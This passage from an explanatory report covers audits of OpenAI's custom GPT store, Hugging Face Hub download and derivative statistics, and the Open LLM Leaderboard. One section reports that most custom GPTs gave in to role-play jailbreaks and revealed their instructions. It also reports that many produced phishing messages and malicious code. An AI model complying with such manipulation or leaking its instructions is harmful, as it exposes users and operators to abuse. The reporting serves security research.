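The 0.27% and 58.7% figures measure different things. Shen and colleagues counted GPTs that openly advertised something forbidden, across as much of the store as they could reach. The Madrid team counted GPTs that would do something forbidden when asked, in three areas it had picked for their risk. A GPT that writes essays for students without advertising it would fail the Madrid test but would not appear in GPTracker's count.

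The 0.27% figure is a minimum. In a hand-labelled sample, the 0.70 cut-off missed about 17% of the misused GPTs. The team also left out legal, financial and medical advice because OpenAI's rules on such advice had become unclear, and its English search terms probably missed many GPTs in other languages.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the misused GPTs delivered what they advertised by sending the suggested opening questions to the 1,314 that had any. Most of these GPTs answered most of the time. Among GPTs that used no tools, the answer rate was 77% for illegal activity and 46% for hate speech. GPTs that called an outside service answered every question about illegal activity, but this result is uncertain because only 49 conversations across all areas of misuse involved such a service. One GPT used an outside service to get adult content from a Japanese website. Better model training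 or a check of the GPT's written instructions might not catch this, because the content comes from the website.

Some builders concealed that their GPTs linked to malicious sites. Shen and colleagues checked the 26,275 web domains in the collected listings with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security vendors. They found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs, most of which looked like ordinary products. One builder had made 80 GPTs, with names suggesting tools such as a coding assistant or a logo designer, and all of them displayed a link to a suspected malware site. GPTs linked to that site had received 139,435 user interactions. Three other builders linked to a harmless-looking address that forwarded visitors to a malicious one.

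OpenAI had verified that these builders owned the domains they displayed. This verification confirms who controls a website but doesn't show whether the site is safe, though a user could easily take a verified domain as a sign of approval.

### Where users' data went

The third audit looked at custom actions, which connect a GPT to outside services. The builder of an action defines its fields, such as "email" or "city". During a conversation, the model determines when to call the service, fills in the fields from what the user has typed and sends them to the service.

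Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, combined two catalogues into a list of 343,122 GPTs. Only 8,192 had an action, and of those, 5,286 had definitions the researchers could read reliably. These 5,286 GPTs had 44,102 fields in total.

The team labelled 775 fields by hand and used them to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a small language model, which then sorted the remaining fields into 83 types. The model had an F1 score of 0.87, averaged over the types, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o.

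About 35% of the fields (15,392) could carry personal or sensitive data. A third of these are less concerning because they held only a web address or the user's language, and excluding them lowers the share to 23%. Another third were open-ended fields that could take in the user's whole message. There were also 779 fields for passwords, 654 for email addresses and 98 for medical history.

The researchers then compared each GPT's fields with its privacy policy. They counted disclosure as complete only if the policy named every type of personal data the GPT could send.

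| Disclosure | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 792 | 15.0% |
| Partial | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| Missing or broken | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| Not assessed (policy not in English) | 232 | 4.4% |

The 15% figure makes disclosure look more common than it was, because 753 of those 792 GPTs had no personal data to disclose. The other 39 requested personal data and disclosed it fully. They were about 1% of the more than 3,900 GPTs in the sample that requested any.

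However, the standard for full disclosure was strict. A policy with the wording "we may collect your personal information" counted as partial, as did a parent company's general policy. Software extracted the claims from each policy, and an AI model matched them to the 83 types with about 88% accuracy, so some complete policies probably ended up in the partial group. Full disclosure would still be rare even with a generous allowance for these errors.

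A field's definition shows only what a GPT can collect. To see what GPTs actually send, Carrillo and colleagues connected them to three small services they had built. A weather service received only the location the user had typed. A service with an open-ended field received the user's entire message, including names, although the field's description included an instruction to remove sensitive details. Some builders had written similar instructions into their own fields, apparently believing that they worked. The third service had a long list of fields, and the model tried to fill in as many as it could.

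OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy but did not review what the policy contained, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). The study checked the links for 109 outside domains, and 92 led to an accessible policy. One of the others was a placeholder address that the builder had never replaced. Carrillo and colleagues found hundreds of policies made with automatic generators, and 388 links to google.com. OpenAI could easily have checked automatically for dead or obviously irrelevant links and required builders to fix them before publishing.

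### How easily GPTs gave way to manipulation

The Madrid team asked GPTs directly for forbidden things. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia tested them with seven kinds of manipulation or misuse and recorded whether each GPT complied (*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, 2025).

Role-play succeeded against 96.5% of the GPTs, while the least successful method, which tells a model to take on an identity without rules, worked on 6%. Of the GPTs tested, 92.9% revealed their instructions, close to the 92% that Su and colleagues found earlier. About 91% produced a phishing message and 69% malicious code. The researchers conclude that more than 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection.

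The paper describes an analysis of 14,904 GPTs drawn at random from a larger catalogue, but the number tested seems to be much smaller. The counts used to calculate the percentages for role-play and revealed instructions add up to about 4,650, partly because the team tested only 200 GPTs from each of two large groups, "Other" and those with no category. The sample is still big, but it underrepresents those groups.

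The 95% figure is also high partly because a GPT had to fail only one of seven tests to be counted, and almost all the GPTs failed the role-play test. Four of the eight uncustomised OpenAI models the team tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, failed that test too, so much of the 95% comes from a fault in the underlying models.

Phishing is harder to explain this way. None of the eight plain models complied with phishing requests, while about 91% of the custom GPTs did, which suggests that customisation weakened the model's refusals considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues found much less difference between GPTs and their models. Their comparison is more reliable because it matched each GPT with a plain model on the same prompts. Ogundoyin and colleagues compared thousands of GPTs with eight models, and they identified the model behind each GPT by asking the GPT, whose answer may be wrong. The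 phishing difference is still too large to dismiss and is worth retesting with matched models.

In both studies, a GPT's popularity gave users little indication of whether it had problems. Ogundoyin and colleagues found high failure rates among both the most and least popular GPTs, and Rodriguez and colleagues found almost no relationship between a GPT's number of chats and whether it followed the rules.

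### What OpenAI did and said

Soon after the store opened, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to reports of companion bots by saying that the company removes GPTs that break its policies "as we see them" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Failing to Destroy Contraband AI Girlfriends Flooding GPT Store*). By late March 2024, the company was telling journalists it had added a new review system (The Decoder, *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam*, 2024).

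OpenAI gave more detail in a transparency report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act. Automated checks ran when a builder first made a GPT shareable and again when the builder submitted it to the store. They relied largely on the technology behind OpenAI's general moderation tool, which checks for content such as harassment, self-harm and violence. A separate tool checked for GPTs that impersonated known brands. Depending on the offence, OpenAI could keep a GPT off the front page, remove it from the store, restrict it to its builder or close the builder's account.

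This may explain some of what the audits found. A tool that looks for violent or hateful text is unlikely to flag a polite offer to write an essay, or a field that collects too much data. OpenAI cited a 42% improvement in an internal test of its moderation model as evidence of accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how many bad GPTs the checks let through.

In September 2024, journalists sent OpenAI a list of more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break its rules. OpenAI removed the pornography generators, deepfake tools and betting advisers, according to Gizmodo's *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and 'Expert' Medical Advice*. Many cheating tools and medical advisers stayed up, and the store's front page was still promoting some of them when the article appeared. One tool for evading AI-writing detectors had passed 50,000 uses. OpenAI chose what to put on the front page, so the store's size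 is a poor excuse for this failure.

Researchers who reported GPTs to OpenAI had very different results. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later, the largest removal in their data. Many had been in the store for months. OpenAI could clearly act quickly once it had a list, but removal did not always last. Five builders published replacements, including one who took about three days to republish "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" as "Vortex GPT".

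Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI their evidence. Five days later, OpenAI replied with interest and directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which they considered unworkable for so many. After another two weeks, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone. Both the form and the kind of violation may help explain the difference from GPTracker's results. The GPTs on GPTracker's list advertised their purpose, while most of those that failed the Madrid test had done something ChatGPT would also do, so OpenAI had little reason to remove them.

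## The Hugging Face Hub: who builds on whom, and what gets downloaded

Anyone with a free account can publish a model on the Hugging Face Hub without prior approval. The files behind each page on the Hub are kept in a folder called a repository, which can hold a model, a dataset or a small application. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which summarised Hugging Face's autumn report.

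### Size and concentration

Hugging Face published *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* on 14 August. Between January and August, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to theCUBE Research, or by about 2,500 a day. By the end of November there were more than 3 million.

Most of these models have hardly any users. In August, 85.6% of them, or about 2.53 million, had fewer than 200 downloads over their whole lifetime. At the other extreme, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, as The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports:

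0.015 × 2,960,000 = 44,400 repositories

The other 2.9 million repositories accounted for the remaining 0.8% of downloads. On average, a repository in the top group had about 8,000 times as many downloads as one outside it.

This makes quality control look more manageable than a catalogue of 3 million models would suggest, since checking those 44,400 repositories would cover nearly everything that people download. At an hour per repository, that would still take one person about 25 years. The remaining 0.8% of downloads is not negligible either. It must be at least 12 million, because one popular model alone had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

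Downloads are also very uneven among the most popular models. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the downloads in that group, and the top 100 had 53.4%.

### What a download count measures

A download means that a computer fetched a model's files from the Hub, not that a new person started using the model. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a test server may download the same model again every time a programmer changes the code. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automatic tests download a small, outdated Meta model called OPT-125M that few people use for anything else.

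The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that search software can compare, had 1.55 billion downloads but only 5,156 likes. According to The AI Wire, only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. People give likes to new, powerful models in the weeks after release, whereas small models accumulate downloads over years because other software depends on them. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported.

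None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and thirteen have a creation date in 2022. Some of those thirteen are probably older. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every existing model that date.

Hugging Face acknowledges that Hub activity doesn't measure private use, use through paid online services or market share. Downloads are therefore a poor guide to how many people rely on a model, and they aren't direct evidence that it works well.

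### Cleaning up five years of downloads

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, tried to measure downloads more realistically by using the Hub's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counting at most one download per user per day. They excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models and 97.6% of downloads.

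With repeat downloads limited, the total for the whole Hub over five years was about 2 billion (the paper gives both 1.7 and 2.2 billion). Yet Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's open models alone had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. The Hub has grown since the study, and Alibaba's figure may include other sites, but repeat downloads probably account for much of the gap.

For many of their results, the researchers also ignored any download of a model more than a year old. They reasoned that better or more efficient versions usually appear within a year, so later downloads come mostly from automatic processes. This filter removes cases like OPT-125M, but it also removes real use, such as downloads for a search engine that has run on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for four years. The filtered figures are better evidence of which models developers are newly adopting than of which ones they depend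 on.

With this filter, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Then Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, drew in many hobbyists and online communities. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 eventually rose from about 20% to more than half.

Documentation of training data got worse over the same period. The share of downloads going to models whose publishers made clear what training data was available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Developers who build on a model without this information can test its behaviour but cannot inspect its training data.

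In its spring 2026 report, Hugging Face attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for a group of 2,875 models, which they formed by combining the top 200 from each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face seems to have confused the two groups.

The spring report also put about half of all models below 200 downloads, compared with 85.6% in August. Hugging Face must have counted differently, because a surge of unused models can't explain the change. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025, but the August percentage implies only about 426,000. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, and publishers are unlikely to have deleted half of the better-used models.

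### Family trees

Laufer and colleagues used the Hub's programming interface to collect the labels in which publishers declare their models' parents, and built their family trees from these labels. They also requested every model card, one at a time.

The researchers found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its declared parent, so only about a tenth of the models on the Hub were fine-tunes with a known origin. Models with undeclared parents are missing from the family trees. The method also separates some obviously related models. For example, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of the same Alibaba model, count as founders of separate families because neither lists the other as its parent.

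Most trees are wide and shallow. Of the fine-tunes with a declared parent, 40,922 (21%) also have a grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) have a great-grandparent. A few chains run to nearly 40 generations. The fine-tunes form almost 120 million pairs of siblings, so at least one parent must have well over a thousand children.

The researchers measured each tree's shape by its structural virality, the average number of steps between any two models in it. In a tree of 101 models, this average is just under 2 if one model is the parent of all the others, and 34 if each model is the child of the one before. Many of the Hub's trees scored low, which means their models spread mainly through many people copying one original rather than through a long series of people building on each other's work.

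A fault in a popular base model can reach thousands of models fine-tuned directly from it, but a correction doesn't reach them automatically. Each full fine-tune has its own copy of the weights, so its publisher has to notice the new version of the base model and train again. By contrast, OpenAI could change the model under every custom GPT at once.

#### How much relatives resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's tags and other catalogue data as a kind of DNA and compared them between relatives. They turned each model's text into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gave rare terms more weight than common ones. They then calculated the cosine similarity of two lists, v and w:

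similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists term by term and adds the products. The denominator divides by the lists' lengths, so that a long entry doesn't look similar to everything. Two models with the same terms in the same proportions score 1, and two with no terms in common score 0.

Models in the same family resembled each other more than models picked at random did. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If every child changed at random, siblings should be closer to their parent than to each other, because each would have drifted from the parent in its own direction. The researchers infer that fine-tuning changes models in consistent ways.

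That inference is reasonable for the catalogue data, though some of the resemblance may come from the labelling. Siblings can share a tag naming their common parent, which the parent would not normally have, and training software often fills in the same fields for all its users. The general trends held when the researchers compared model cards and tried other measures of similarity. But they did not examine the weights or run the models in these tests, so two siblings with nearly identical entries could still behave very differently.

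### What changes from parent to child

Of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, about 48,000 (15%) had different licences. Changes between two licences usually went mainly in one direction, whereas if publishers chose new licences at random, changes from licence A to licence B would be about as common as changes from B to A. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order that matched 84% of the changes.

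The order runs from more restrictive licences to more permissive ones. The licences Google wrote for Gemma and Meta wrote for several versions of Llama come near the start, along with licences that ban particular uses. Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, comes later. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel pressure to be open more than they fear legal action. Some publishers may have picked the most familiar licence from a menu.

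Languages need a different measure because a model can list several:

change = 1 − (languages both models list / languages either model lists)

If a parent lists English, French and Thai and its child lists only English, they share one language out of three, so the change is two thirds. Derivatives tended to list far fewer languages than their parents, and the languages they kept or added were overwhelmingly English. More than 75% of the models that named any language listed English. Chinese came second, at 4.4%.

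A child model that no longer lists Thai may still work well in Thai. Its publisher might have tested only English, or written the label without much thought. Thai users face much the same problem whether or not the model has lost the ability, since nobody now vouches for its performance in Thai.

Documentation also shrinks, and some of it is generated automatically. The wording that marks automatic text appeared in the model cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantized models, so it probably comes from training software. An automatic card can record settings accurately, but the model's creator has to add any explanation of why they made it or what went wrong in testing.

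### Breaking a parent's licence

Changing the licence label on a Gemma derivative can break the parent model's terms. The Gemma licence that Laufer and colleagues examined required anyone who distributed a derivative to include a copy of the licence. It also banned certain uses, including sexually explicit chatbots. In their data, derivatives that dropped this licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which bans those uses.

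Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma and uploads the result under the MIT licence. A company finds the model, reads that the licence allows unlimited use and sale, and builds a sexual chatbot. The developer has broken Google's terms by leaving out Google's licence. The company may also be breaking them, even though it followed the only licence it saw, because the developer could not grant rights that Google had withheld.

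Not all of the 48,000 licence changes are violations. Switching from Apache 2.0 to MIT is often harmless if the publisher keeps the required notices, a company can put new terms on its own model, and someone who publishes an adapter may intend the licence to cover only the adapter's weights. But an MIT label on a model derived from Gemma is good reason to check whether the change was allowed.

Hugging Face has the parent model's licence and the child model's licence in the same database, so it could warn a publisher about an incompatible choice before the page goes live. The check would take little effort and would miss only cases where the publisher hadn't named the parent or had labelled it wrongly. A lawyer would still have to settle the harder cases.

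### Who supplies the base models

Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common starting point. Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives in the August report, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to Constellation Research. That ratio implies about 58,000 for Meta, of which about 32,000 came from Llama. Google had 82,506. Developers were adding between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

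Alibaba claims more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's count from the same month. Alibaba's figure may include models on other hubs or models whose publishers did not name Qwen as the parent.

An earlier, somewhat smaller count in *hf derivatives monthly* breaks derivatives down by type. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the table leaves out a small "other" group.

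| Supplier | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 70% | 21% | 7% |
| Google | 74,703 | 52% | 43% | 4% |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Meta | 38,818 | 34% | 54% | 9% |

Black Forest Labs makes the FLUX image generators, which people mostly adapt to draw a particular style or subject. A small adapter is usually enough for this. The company's almost 39,000 derivatives come from only 17 base models. Meta's row excludes 14,116 derivatives of models that the company published under its older name, Facebook.

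The AI Wire attributes Qwen's lead to regular releases, a wide choice of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence makes Qwen safer to build on because a publisher who puts a permissive licence on a Qwen derivative is less likely to break Qwen's terms.

Wallstreetcn reported that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese models. A company's nationality on the Hub may therefore be a poor guide to where its model came from.

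National download figures have the same difficulty. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. Longpre and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they credited downloads to the account that uploaded the model: for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), working from that study's public dashboard, put the Chinese share of downloads of recent models in 2025 above 45%. The dashboard uses less precise data than the study, and the shares also depend on whether a download of a German developer's compressed copy of Qwen counts as German or Chinese.

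### Accounts that repackage models

A large share of downloads come from accounts that did not train the models they distribute. These accounts compress a model, convert it to another file format or prepare it for further training, then publish the result on their own page. Longpre and colleagues describe them as a new layer between base model developers and users.

The largest in their study was lmstudio-community, which publishes models ready for LM Studio, a program for running them on an ordinary computer. It had 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention that year, had 9.6%, and Qwen's own account had 4.6%.

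Some accounts that repackage models have become important sources of derivatives. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, had the third-most derivatives in the August report, behind Qwen and Google. Many of its models are repackaged Qwen models, so Qwen's own count understates its influence.

Model makers leave most of this work to others. The August report found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and Qwen had published only 54 of them. The conversions help many people who could not run the originals, but a user who thinks of a model as "Qwen" will often have a file that Alibaba has never tested. That user has no easy way to tell whether bad answers come from the original training, the compression or a mistake in the conversion.

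A repackager may handle hundreds of models, and so can notice faults that individual users would miss, but can also spread the same mistake widely if careless. Repackagers get more downloads by publishing quickly, whether or not they are careful, because people want a usable copy of a popular model as soon as it comes out.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face but had not completed the purchase by 6 December 2026. The deal raises a question about the Hub's neutrality because Nvidia also publishes models there. Nvidia and its rival AMD each added more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company besides these two, and many were tuned to run well on the publisher's own chips. If the purchase were completed, AMD would be distributing its models through a site owned by its main competitor.

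Hugging Face defines the trending score that it uses to order models on the Hub, so a new owner could give its own models a small advantage without removing anyone else's, and users might never notice. Nvidia could also favour file formats or software that work best on its hardware. That would be harder to call unfair, because many users already have that hardware.

Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to keep the Hub open, though. Developers disclosed the training hardware for about half of the leading models in Hugging Face's autumn report. Nvidia's chips were used for 41.6% of all the leading models, or more than four fifths of those with disclosed hardware. A rival's popular model can still lead to sales of Nvidia chips, so driving other developers away would damage Nvidia's business. Subtle favouritism therefore seems a more realistic danger than closing the Hub to competitors.

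Outside researchers could detect some favouritism by comparing a model's position with its public likes and downloads over time. But Longpre and colleagues needed Hugging Face's internal logs to count each user no more than once a day, and after the purchase Nvidia would decide who gets to see those logs.

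## The Open LLM Leaderboard: ranking derivatives by test score

Download counts are weak evidence of how well a model works. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face also ranked language models by test score on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Any publisher could submit a model, and Hugging Face ran the tests itself.

The Open LLM Leaderboard began when a team at Hugging Face tried to compare published results and found it almost impossible. According to the company's 2024 post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers announced scores without the code used to produce them, and often used the prompts that best suited their own model. The team decided to test every model on the same questions in the same order.

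### How a submission got its score

A publisher submitted the name of a model on the Hub, and the model joined a queue. Hugging Face tested it when its research computers were free, using free software from the research group EleutherAI. For a multiple-choice question, the software recorded which listed answer the model gave the highest probability. For a maths problem, the model wrote out a solution, and the software compared the result with the answer key. Hugging Face ranked the models by their average score across all the tests.

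The first version's tests included MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; GSM8K, which has school maths word problems; and TruthfulQA, which has questions that tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions.

In 2023, the leaderboard was one of the few ways to narrow down thousands of fine-tunes when looking for a good small chat model. Many model cards had no test results, and the results that publishers reported were hard to compare. The leaderboard put the models in one sortable table. It drew more than 2 million visitors in the ten months before the 2024 post, and about 300,000 people used it each month. It also gave hobbyists a free chance to place above Meta or Google. Hugging Face had tested about 7,500 models by mid-2024, and its evaluation team now puts the final total at over 11,000.

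The leaderboard tested every model in the same way but scored some of them incorrectly. In the maths test GSM8K, the software treated a colon as the end of an answer, so it cut off models that wrote "Here is the solution:" before solving the problem. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI scored 0 for this reason and later did well on harder maths. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that its software had rejected correct answers to another maths test because of their formatting. It rescored 3,751 submissions, which raised the average on that test by 4.66 percentage points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

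### Contamination, merges and copies

A test is supposed to estimate how well a model will do on questions it has not seen. If the model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them, the model can score well from memory, which developers call contamination. Hugging Face found signs of contamination especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because some popular fine-tuning datasets contained questions from both.

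Contamination can be accidental. A developer may download a dataset that someone else assembled from a dozen sources without learning that one of them was a test. Outsiders can compare the model's score with its score on fresh questions of similar difficulty, but a gap only suggests contamination and doesn't prove it. Hugging Face noticed that some models with high GSM8K scores scored near zero on the harder MATH test. Those models may have memorised GSM8K, but MATH also required answers in a strict format, and wordy chat models lost marks for not following it.

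Merges made the problem harder to trace. Some of the leaderboard's top models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging. If one ancestor had memorised test answers, its descendants could inherit some of that advantage, and their publishers might not know. Merging is quick and takes little computing power, so a developer could combine several high scorers in different proportions and submit all the results. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models tend to score higher than their actual performance warrants.

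Users sometimes submitted many variants of one model at once, which filled the queue and the table with near-identical entries. On the leaderboard's Hugging Face forum, one user asked the team to detect duplicates by hashing the weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have the same hash. Comparing hashes would have caught exact copies but missed near-identical variants, because changing even one weight slightly produces a completely different hash.

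Only a few people maintained the ranking, and thousands of developers had a reason to game it. The forum also had a long-running thread on ways to detect contamination. When a user asked for news in TNTOutburst's *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*, the team replied that it had put those discussions on hold to finish new evaluation software.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if nobody cheats, the winner of a large contest has probably been lucky. Imagine 1,000 equally good models, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. Hugging Face gives each of them a test of 1,000 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true figure by chance, is:

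√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.45 percentage points

Most scores will be within 3 points of 70%. But the best of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.24 standard errors above the middle. The top model should therefore score about 4.7 points too high:

70 + 3.24 × 1.45 ≈ 74.7%

It would rank first by luck alone, and its expected score on new questions would be 70%, the same as every other model's.

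This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, and on the leaderboard they were not, because every model answered the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, which makes them too high but doesn't help one model beat another. Only the luck that models don't share can do that. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess of the top score shrinks to:

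3.24 × 1.45 × √(1 − ρ)

The table shows the excess in percentage points for contests of different sizes.

| Equally good models | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to get the same questions wrong, so the right-hand column probably describes them better. An excess of 1.5 points can still reorder models with similar scores. Averaging over several tests further reduces the effect of luck because it increases the number of questions.

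A publisher can use the same effect on purpose by submitting many variants. If 20 equally good variants have independent errors, the publisher can expect the best to score about 2.7 points above its true level. Near-identical variants gain less because their errors are mostly the same. Merging can involve two rounds of selection, as the developer picks parents that scored well on the leaderboard's questions, then keeps whichever merge scores best on them. This probably accounts for some of the inflated scores that Hugging Face saw in merges, even where no parent had memorised anything.

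### The 2024 redesign

By mid-2024, the best models were reaching human-level scores on several of the original tests, which made the models hard to tell apart. Hugging Face replaced the whole set of tests in June.

| New test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions with ten possible answers instead of MMLU's four |
| GPQA | Science questions written by specialists with doctorates |
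| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries of about 1,000 words |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems from school maths competitions |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions, such as including a given word |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks in logic, arithmetic and language |

The company also changed how it averaged the results. Guessing gets about 50% on a test with two choices per question and 0% on a test where the model must write the answer, so raw scores aren't comparable. The new scale set the guessing level to 0 and a perfect score to 100:

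normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Suppose model A scores 52% on a two-choice test and 0% on a written one, while model B scores 40% and 10%. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25, even though both models are guessing on the first test and only B gets any answers right on the second. After normalisation, A's scores are 4 and 0, for an average of 2. Hugging Face treats a score below the guessing level as 0, so B's scores are 0 and 10, for an average of 5.

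Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The new results also showed that fine-tuning can make a model worse at some tasks. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 4.92 on GPQA, while the base model scored 19.67. Hugging Face wondered whether the extensive chat training had damaged the model's expert knowledge.

To handle the number of variants, Hugging Face let logged-in users vote on which models to test first and highlighted a list of models chosen by its staff and the community. This saved computing time, but models that already had an audience got their scores sooner. Unknown publishers, who most needed an independent score, could wait longest for one even if their fine-tunes were excellent.

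New questions avoided the contamination that had built up on the old ones, but most of the new tests were also public. Developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and use the scores to choose between variants. Hugging Face mostly chose tests that seemed uncontaminated at the time, and only GPQA had access controls to help prevent later contamination.

### The closure and what replaced it

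Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Its maintainers, led by Clémentine Fourrier, said the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed. They also feared that the ranking would push developers to pursue improvements that no longer mattered. Two months later, Nolan (2025), in *It's getting harder to tell which company is winning the AI race*, reported similar concerns about outdated tests from Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder.

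Announcing the news on the Hub, burtenshaw recommended several specialised leaderboards run by other groups and welcomed the chance to share the work instead of relying on one company. One user replied angrily that these rankings mostly covered models from large providers, and that people who trained their own models now had nowhere to compare them. The user had a personal stake, having apparently made one of the top-ranked fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, but the complaint was fair, because a specialised leaderboard with a few dozen famous models is not much help in choosing between thousands of derivatives.

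In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced a replacement that lets anyone, not just a model's publisher, propose a result for that model. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), a test's page on the Hub can now host its own leaderboard, and each model's page stores that model's scores. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the Hub records each change to a score, so users can see its history. A "verified" badge marks results that can be reproduced.

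The badge is useful, but a reproducible score can still be contaminated, because a model that has memorised a test will get the same high score every time. The new system also depends on somebody choosing to test a model. Under the old leaderboard, publishers could add a model to a queue, and Hugging Face would score it under the same conditions as every other model. Now an obscure fine-tune may have no scores, or only the ones its publisher chose to report.

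### Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B shows why reported scores need checking. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced it as the world's best open-weight model. It was a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that Shumer said could detect and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. The announced scores included 99.2% on GSM8K.

Outsiders who downloaded the weights could not reproduce the results. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that the model did worse than the Llama model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private version running on a server. That version scored better, but the testers could not confirm which model was producing the answers. Later uploads did not match the announced scores either, and Shumer apologised within a week.

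In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, reported that a bug in their testing code had inflated some of the scores. The corrected GSM8K score was about 95%. At the least, the model's developer had wanted to believe in it and announced a surprisingly good result without checking it carefully enough.

Because the weights were public, the problem was easy to find, and outsiders raised doubts within days. Reflection 70B drew this attention because Shumer claimed to have beaten the whole field. Most fine-tunes don't, and nobody is likely to rerun the tests for a model with 40 downloads and a modest claim.

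In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 well-known models on the Hub and found users having the same trouble reproducing reported scores. Benchmarks came up only 12 times, though. Users had far more to say about getting access to models and getting them to run.

### Do users find the best derivatives?

If users were good at finding the best models, the most popular ones would score highest. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen tested this in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) on more than 2,000 models from four families, descended from Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Models in the same family cost about the same to run, so users can choose a better one without paying much more.

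The researchers gave the models 2,500 questions, about 500 from each of five tests. They called a model a hidden gem if it was outside the top 1% of its family by downloads, inside the top 1% by score, and better than every model in the popular group. They found one in every family on every test, and another for the combined score. The table gives two of these comparisons as percentages.

| Family | Maths (GSM8K): popular model | Maths: gem | All five tests: popular model | All five tests: gem |
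|---|---|---|---|---|
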